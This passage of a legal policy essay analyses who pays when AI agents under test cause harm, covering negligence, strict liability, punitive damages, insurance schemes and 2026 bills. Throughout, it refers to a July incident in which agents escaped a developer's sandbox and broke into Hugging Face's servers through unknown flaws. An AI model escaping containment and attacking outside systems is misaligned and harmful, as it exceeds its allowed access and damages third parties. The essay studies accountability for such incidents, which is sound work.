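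AB 316 removes one defense, but it doesn't make the developer liable. Hugging Face would still have to prove every part of its negligence claim, including that it suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. OpenAI could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its precautions were reasonable or that someone else was partly at fault.

These arguments can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable company would have expected agents to find an unknown flaw in this software, but not that it isn't responsible because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. Both arguments blame something the agents did, but the first is also a claim about how careful OpenAI was. A judge will have to decide how much evidence about the agents' independence a developer may present to show that it was careful.

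AB 316 also doesn't help prosecutors. It applies to civil claims for harm, so it can't supply the intent that the CFAA requires.

### Dividing the bill

Besides OpenAI, the breach involved JFrog's software, the cloud host Modal and Hugging Face. The agents entered Hugging Face through two flaws in its own software for processing datasets.

To hold JFrog or Modal liable, Hugging Face would have to show that the company was careless, for instance by ignoring a known flaw, and not just that it was connected to the attack. The published facts give little support for a claim against either.

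If several parties are at fault, a California jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. Suppose a hacked company loses $5 million, and the jury finds the AI developer 75% at fault, a software supplier 10%, a cloud host 5% and the victim 10%. The victim's share reduces its compensation to $4.5 million. Because the loss is economic, the victim can demand the whole $4.5 million from the developer, which must try to recover $500,000 from the supplier and $250,000 from the host. If the supplier is bankrupt, the other defendants have to cover its share.

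In many other states, each defendant owes only its own share, so the supplier's bankruptcy would cost the victim $500,000. In Alabama and a few other places, a victim who was even slightly careless usually recovers nothing in a negligence claim, so the same 10% of fault would cost the victim the full $4.5 million.

The Hand formula also applies to victims. The owner of the drifting barge sought compensation for the sinking, but the court reduced its claim because it had left the barge unattended. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have found its two flaws first. Hugging Face would reply that it took reasonable precautions for a company of its size, and that it detected the attack before OpenAI did. A clinic that had ignored a security update for a year would have a weaker claim.

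Yao proposes using an agent's logs to divide fault between the parties, since the logs can show when the agent departed from its task and who could have stopped it. That seems sensible, but the developer usually holds most of the logs. For example, Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of their messages and reasoning.

Contracts can change who finally pays. OpenAI's agreement with JFrog might limit how much OpenAI can recover from its supplier, and an outside tester such as Irregular might have promised to reimburse its customers for certain mistakes. These agreements would not normally reduce what a developer owes to someone who never signed them.

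If the victim's insurer pays for the damage, it can often sue the company responsible, even if the victim would prefer to stay on good terms with that company. But Zick warns that insurers wrote their cyber policies with human attackers in mind, and that some policies may exclude or limit losses caused by AI. A victim with such a policy could find that neither the developer nor its own insurer has to pay.

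## Should developers pay for harm even when they were careful?

When a careful developer's AI agent escapes containment and wipes a stranger's files, negligence law leaves the stranger with the loss, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay.

The Trump administration says it would rather rely on liability law than write new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks expect this approach to work better, but that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough. Scholars and lawmakers have proposed changes, some of which would make developers pay for harm without proof of carelessness.

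### The flooded mine

In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired engineers to build a reservoir on his land. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a mine that Thomas Fletcher worked nearby. Rylands had hired apparently competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, so he had not been careless, but he still had to pay. Judge Colin Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in or answer for the damage. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, in *Rylands v Fletcher*.

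A model in a sandbox looks a lot like water in a reservoir. Irregular, the contractor whose test environments were open to the internet, is in the position of the engineers who built the reservoir. Under Blackburn's rule, Anthropic could not have avoided paying by pointing out that the mistake was Irregular's.

English courts have since narrowed the rule so much that it would probably be useless to Hugging Face. The Lords themselves limited it to "non-natural" uses of land. In the 1940s they refused to apply it when a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 1993 they required the kind of damage to be foreseeable, and in 2003 they confirmed that the rule protects only interests in land. Breaking into a company's servers doesn't damage anyone's land. Australia's highest court went further in 1994 and absorbed the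 rule into negligence.

### Is testing a hacking model abnormally dangerous?

American courts developed the same idea into a rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage its debris does, however carefully it worked. Many courts decide which other activities qualify by weighing together six factors from section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Usually no single factor is enough.

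The answer for a hacking test depends heavily on how the developer sets it up.

| Factor | Test with a route to the internet | Test on a physically disconnected network |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Yes, if data counts as a belonging, since agents have broken into several companies | Low risk |
| The harm is likely to be great | Modest so far, but an attack on a hospital could be severe | Much the same if an agent did get out |
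| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Partly true, because agents find flaws that nobody knew about | Care removes most of the risk |
| The activity is uncommon | Yes | Yes |
| The place is unsuitable | Arguably, because strangers' computers are within reach | No |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Doubtful, because tests reveal what models can do | No |

The factor about reasonable care would probably cause the most argument. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical maker strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a rail tanker near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the leak seemed to result from carelessness, which negligence law could deal with. OpenAI could make the same argument about its missing monitor, but it would have to concede that more care would have helped. If it argued instead that no precaution could have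 stopped agents from finding an unknown flaw, it would be making the case for strict liability. Hugging Face could claim both negligence and strict liability, and OpenAI would struggle to defeat one claim without strengthening the other.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, points out that developers themselves describe models that keep getting better at hacking and guardrails that are bound to be imperfect. If some danger remains however careful everyone is, he suggests, the law could treat advanced AI like dynamite. The company hosting a model and the person using it might then share liability for harm from testing or use, even if they had been careful. Judges and juries would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what a careful developer would have done, and companies would have more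 reason to invent better safeguards.

Porcaro admits that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and a hack often causes only financial loss or data theft. He thinks courts could extend the rule to hacks, especially those that lead to physical harm, and that state legislatures could also do so.

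Hugging Face's negligence claim might fail because no machine was physically broken, and a strict liability claim could fail for the same reason. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it does not expand the kinds of loss a court will compensate. A new law would have to do that separately. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would cover financial harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026).

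The American rule also does not cover every consequence of an accident. In 1954 a court in Washington State rejected a claim from a mink farmer whose animals, frightened by distant blasting, had killed their young. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because of the risk of flying rock, and the court would not extend strict liability to harm caused by the animals' fright. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to pay for servers its agents damaged but not for the losses of an investor who heard the news and sold shares in a panic.

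### What would a careful developer do differently?

Liability for negligence depends mostly on how carefully a developer runs a test, and much less on whether the test is worth running. Suppose a hacking test is worth $300,000 to the developer but causes outsiders an expected loss of $500,000, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a developer that takes those precautions pays nothing, so it runs the test even though the test does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $200,000 on average, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to learn the same thing.

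Strict liability also encourages precautions that no court would have required. Before OpenAI built its offline collection of web pages, a victim would have had trouble persuading a jury that every careful developer needed one. But a developer that expects to pay for every escape has a reason to build one anyway.

Under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove who caused the harm, so the rule doesn't help an organisation that never noticed a break-in or can't tell whose agents were responsible.

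### When the loss is bigger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so strict liability can make a developer account for only a fraction of the harm it risks. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million, or 1% of that.

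Now suppose a $500 million precaution would halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, ten times its cost. But it would save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court might order. A large developer can deliberately create this situation by moving its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, but usually only if the parent abused the arrangement or was itself at fault.

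In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, proposed making developers pay in advance for disasters too large to insure. When an AI system causes harm that a court can compensate, and the accident shows that the developer also risked such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk.

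For example, suppose a weakness in a developer's containment creates a 10% chance each year of a $20 million break-in and a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year, but if the developer has only $100 billion to pay with, its expected payment is just $1 million a year. To make the developer pay the other $99 million, a court would have to add $990 million to the compensation for each break-in ($99 million ÷ 10%).

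The award depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the same calculation would give punitive damages of $99 billion, nearly the whole value of the company. A jury would have to choose between these figures with very little evidence. The proposal also works only if the small accident comes before the big one.

Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would drop that requirement, and a legislature could remove it, but the constitutional limit on the size of punitive damages would be harder to overcome. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be acceptable if they are ten or more times the compensation, and punitive damages of $990 million would be about 50 times compensation of $20 million.

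Still, Weil's idea fits the July breach well, because under ordinary compensation rules OpenAI would pay only for the clean-up and not for the far worse damage it risked.

### Insurance, a cap and the state

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposes a special liability regime modeled on the nuclear industry's. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict (it would pay even if it had been careful), exclusive (no one else would be liable) and limited (the amount would be capped). The developer would also have to insure against this liability.

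Strict liability here means the developer loses most of its usual defences, including the defence that it was careful. It could still argue that a victim failed to limit the damage.

Under exclusive liability, only the developer pays, even if a supplier's mistake contributed to the harm. A company like JFrog would then not need its own insurance against an AI disaster, which would leave insurers with more money to cover the developer. It would also mean fewer lawsuits over who pays what share. But suppliers would have less reason to be careful, so the developer would have to choose them well.

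Trout would cap what a developer owes, but set the cap well above what developers could afford and require them to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a legal cap favors the industry less than it might seem to. He doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them scale back their work. He also thinks AI's possible benefits to people other than its developers are a reason to keep premiums affordable.

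With a $200 billion cap, the developer in the example would pay a premium of at least $200 million a year if the 1-in-1,000 risk were annual. The premium would be twice the developer's expected loss without insurance, but only 2% of the expected harm. Victims of a disaster could also collect twice as much. The $500 million precaution would save the developer $100 million a year in premiums, so it might pay for itself in about five years, but only if the developer planned that far ahead and the precaution lasted. Trout accepts that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

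Insurance may do more to counter wishful thinking. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that underestimate the risks most. If the developer in the example believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, it expects to lose only $1 million and carries on. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 will charge it $200 million, which the developer has to pay whatever it believes.

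When the law caps a developer's liability, either the government pays for damage above the cap or the victims go uncompensated for it. In the United States, nuclear operators buy private insurance and must all contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs above that. Japan made operators' liability unlimited, but the operator of the Fukushima plant had only about ¥120 billion of required insurance cover, and compensation has passed ¥10 trillion. The state had to support the company financially so that it could pay.

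In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether taxpayers should back AI companies. Governments can justify backing vaccines because vaccination protects everyone, but it is less obvious that a private AI system does. A developer that expects a government bailout also has less to fear from a disaster. Charging developers for the state's guarantee would reduce both problems, though officials would have to price a risk that private insurers had refused to cover.

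Tran also points out that national schemes work badly when harm crosses borders. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He never sued, but a case like his raises hard questions about which country's courts and laws apply. Victims of the Medicare breach could face the same questions, and an American compensation fund might not cover them.

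### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. An insurer can reduce this risk by making the company pay part of each loss, charging more for bad practices, inspecting the premises or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples of both outcomes. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information.

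Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are not the company's customers. Customers leave a company whose product hurts them, but they have less reason to leave one whose agents break into somebody else's computers. Deterring that kind of harm therefore depends more on liability and insurance.

The nuclear industry is his main model. Its liability insurer sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. Another insurer, a mutual owned by its policyholders, requires members to join an industry safety body. After two senior executives at a power company ignored warnings, that body once passed the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

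A mutual insurer gives rivals a reason to care about each other's safety. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google insured one another, each would pay for the others' disasters, so each would want the others' sandboxes checked. They would probably need independent inspectors, since none of them would let a competitor read its research code.

Trout doubts that the market will produce such an insurer by itself. He suggests that governments require insurance for catastrophic risks and encourage a single specialised insurer for a few major developers. He would forbid developers from relying on a "captive", an insurer owned entirely by the company it insures, because a captive has little reason to be strict with its owner and may leave the risk with the developer.

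He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gives him a professional interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than he suggests in one respect, because inspecting one model teaches an insurer little about the next. An AI insurer would need something like the continuous access that embedded evaluators have.

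An insurer that covers catastrophes would also ignore most break-ins. It might have taken an interest in the break-in at Hugging Face as a near miss, but a clinic that lost its appointment records would need ordinary liability law to recover its losses.

### Would strict liability backfire?

Some opponents of strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even when they were careful, worry that it would stop useful research. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) warns of a chilling effect while the United States is competing with China. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI treats lost innovation as the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for harm they cause.

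Strict liability can stop developers from running worthwhile tests, because developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. Suppose a hacking test is worth $500,000 to the developer and $2 million to other companies, which learn how to defend themselves. Its expected cost to outsiders is $1 million. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but under strict liability the developer would lose $500,000 on average and cancel the test. The government could fix this by paying for part of it. That would be fairer than the present arrangement, in which whoever the agents happen to attack bears the losses.

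RedState also compares the idea to suing a car manufacturer because robbers used its car to get away. The comparison has some force when a criminal misuses a released model, and The Fulcrum summarises a policy framework that would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools. But in July no third party misused the model, which escaped on its own while its developer was testing it.

A more serious worry is that making careful developers pay for harm could discourage disclosure. Anthropic searched its test records for break-ins and notified the victims it could reach. If each notice also committed Anthropic to paying, another developer might decide not to look. Negligence law also discourages looking, but less so, because a careful developer can report an accident without expecting to pay.

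Suppose a break-in costs the victim $5 million and there is a 30% chance that anyone will trace it to the developer. A developer that reports it pays $5 million, while one that hides it pays $1.5 million on average. To make hiding cost as much as reporting, the law would need to add a penalty for concealment of about $11.7 million, because the developer would then face a 30% chance of paying $16.7 million, or $5 million on average. The harder an incident is to trace, the larger the penalty has to be. Eastland reports that in October a new White House task force told companies they must disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences. A fixed penalty would be much more useful, along with protection for employees who report what they know.

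Strict liability could also hurt small developers, which can't absorb one large judgment as easily as Google can. Trout's answer is that AI tends towards a few dominant companies anyway, but that does little to help the small ones. A better answer is to base insurance premiums on what a developer does. A start-up that builds an appointment-booking assistant should pay very little, and one that trains agents to hack should pay a lot. Exempting every small company would be a mistake, because a company with no money is least able to compensate its victims.

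Careful developers would pay less under strict liability because they have fewer accidents. This mostly answers the last objection, that careful and careless developers would pay alike, so nobody would bother to be careful. In the earlier Hand formula example, a $400,000 monitor prevented an average loss of $800,000 once agents had already escaped. Under strict liability the developer would have to cover that loss, so buying the monitor would save it $400,000 on average.

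The objection does hold when losses exceed what a company can pay. Suppose the earlier developer, with $100 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, could halve that risk by spending $80 million. Under strict liability, the developer can lose at most its $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected damages and isn't worth buying. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, which saves it $100 million in expected damages. Negligence law therefore gives the better incentive here, as long as a court would recognise that reasonable care requires the precaution.

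Compulsory insurance restores the developer's incentive to take precautions under strict liability. With $200 billion of cover, a precaution that halves the risk would cut the premium by $100 million, more than the precaution costs. This only works if the insurer checks that the developer has taken the precaution.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also thought existing state law could adapt to AI, but warned that hacking laws might fail because prosecutors must prove intent.

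Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced the next day with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, requires fault, although his summary sounds like strict liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable.

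The Hawley–Murphy bill would solve much of the problem Hugging Face faced if a similar case arose. It would apply the federal hacking law to developers with poor safeguards, which would probably let a victim recover clean-up costs without proving that anyone meant to attack it, but a developer with good safeguards would still owe nothing.

Two House drafts deal more directly with harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording fits the July breach well, because it makes the developer's lack of intent part of the claim instead of a defence. But if the bill exempts developers that took reasonable care, the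 provision would turn back into negligence law.

*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), victims would not have to prove that the model was defective, and a developer that publishes its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Universities, users and businesses that deploy someone else's model would be exempt. The bill would let victims pursue every frontier developer that contributed to the harm, whereas Trout would make one developer pay for everything.

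The bill would also protect those businesses from contracts that pass the cost on to them. One large AI provider's terms already make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for the largest disasters if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer whose carelessness fell short of recklessness could then kill many people and owe their families nothing. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Supporters can argue that the threat of ruinous lawsuits would deter useful work, but capping liability and requiring insurance would address that and still pay the victims.

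| Proposal | When a developer would have to pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | For the largest disasters, only if it was at least reckless or had not published safety reports | State Senate bill |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It should have known that its agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | US Senate bill; not passed by 9 November |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent harms a third party, who would find it easier to sue | House draft of 7 October |
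| SAFE AI Act | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | House discussion draft in early December |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Its frontier model causes a catastrophe, however careful it was | Model bill for states |

Of these, the SAFE AI Act would probably help a company in Hugging Face's position the most. The model bill covers only catastrophes, and SB 3444 would leave ordinary break-ins to existing law.

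The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then. Most new liability laws apply only to harm that happens after they take effect, but the AI LEAD Act would cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the bill in 2025 to let people bring product liability claims over AI systems. If it passed, Hugging Face might have a new claim over the July breach, provided a court accepted that an unreleased research model was a product. Congress could not make the breach a crime after the fact, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.
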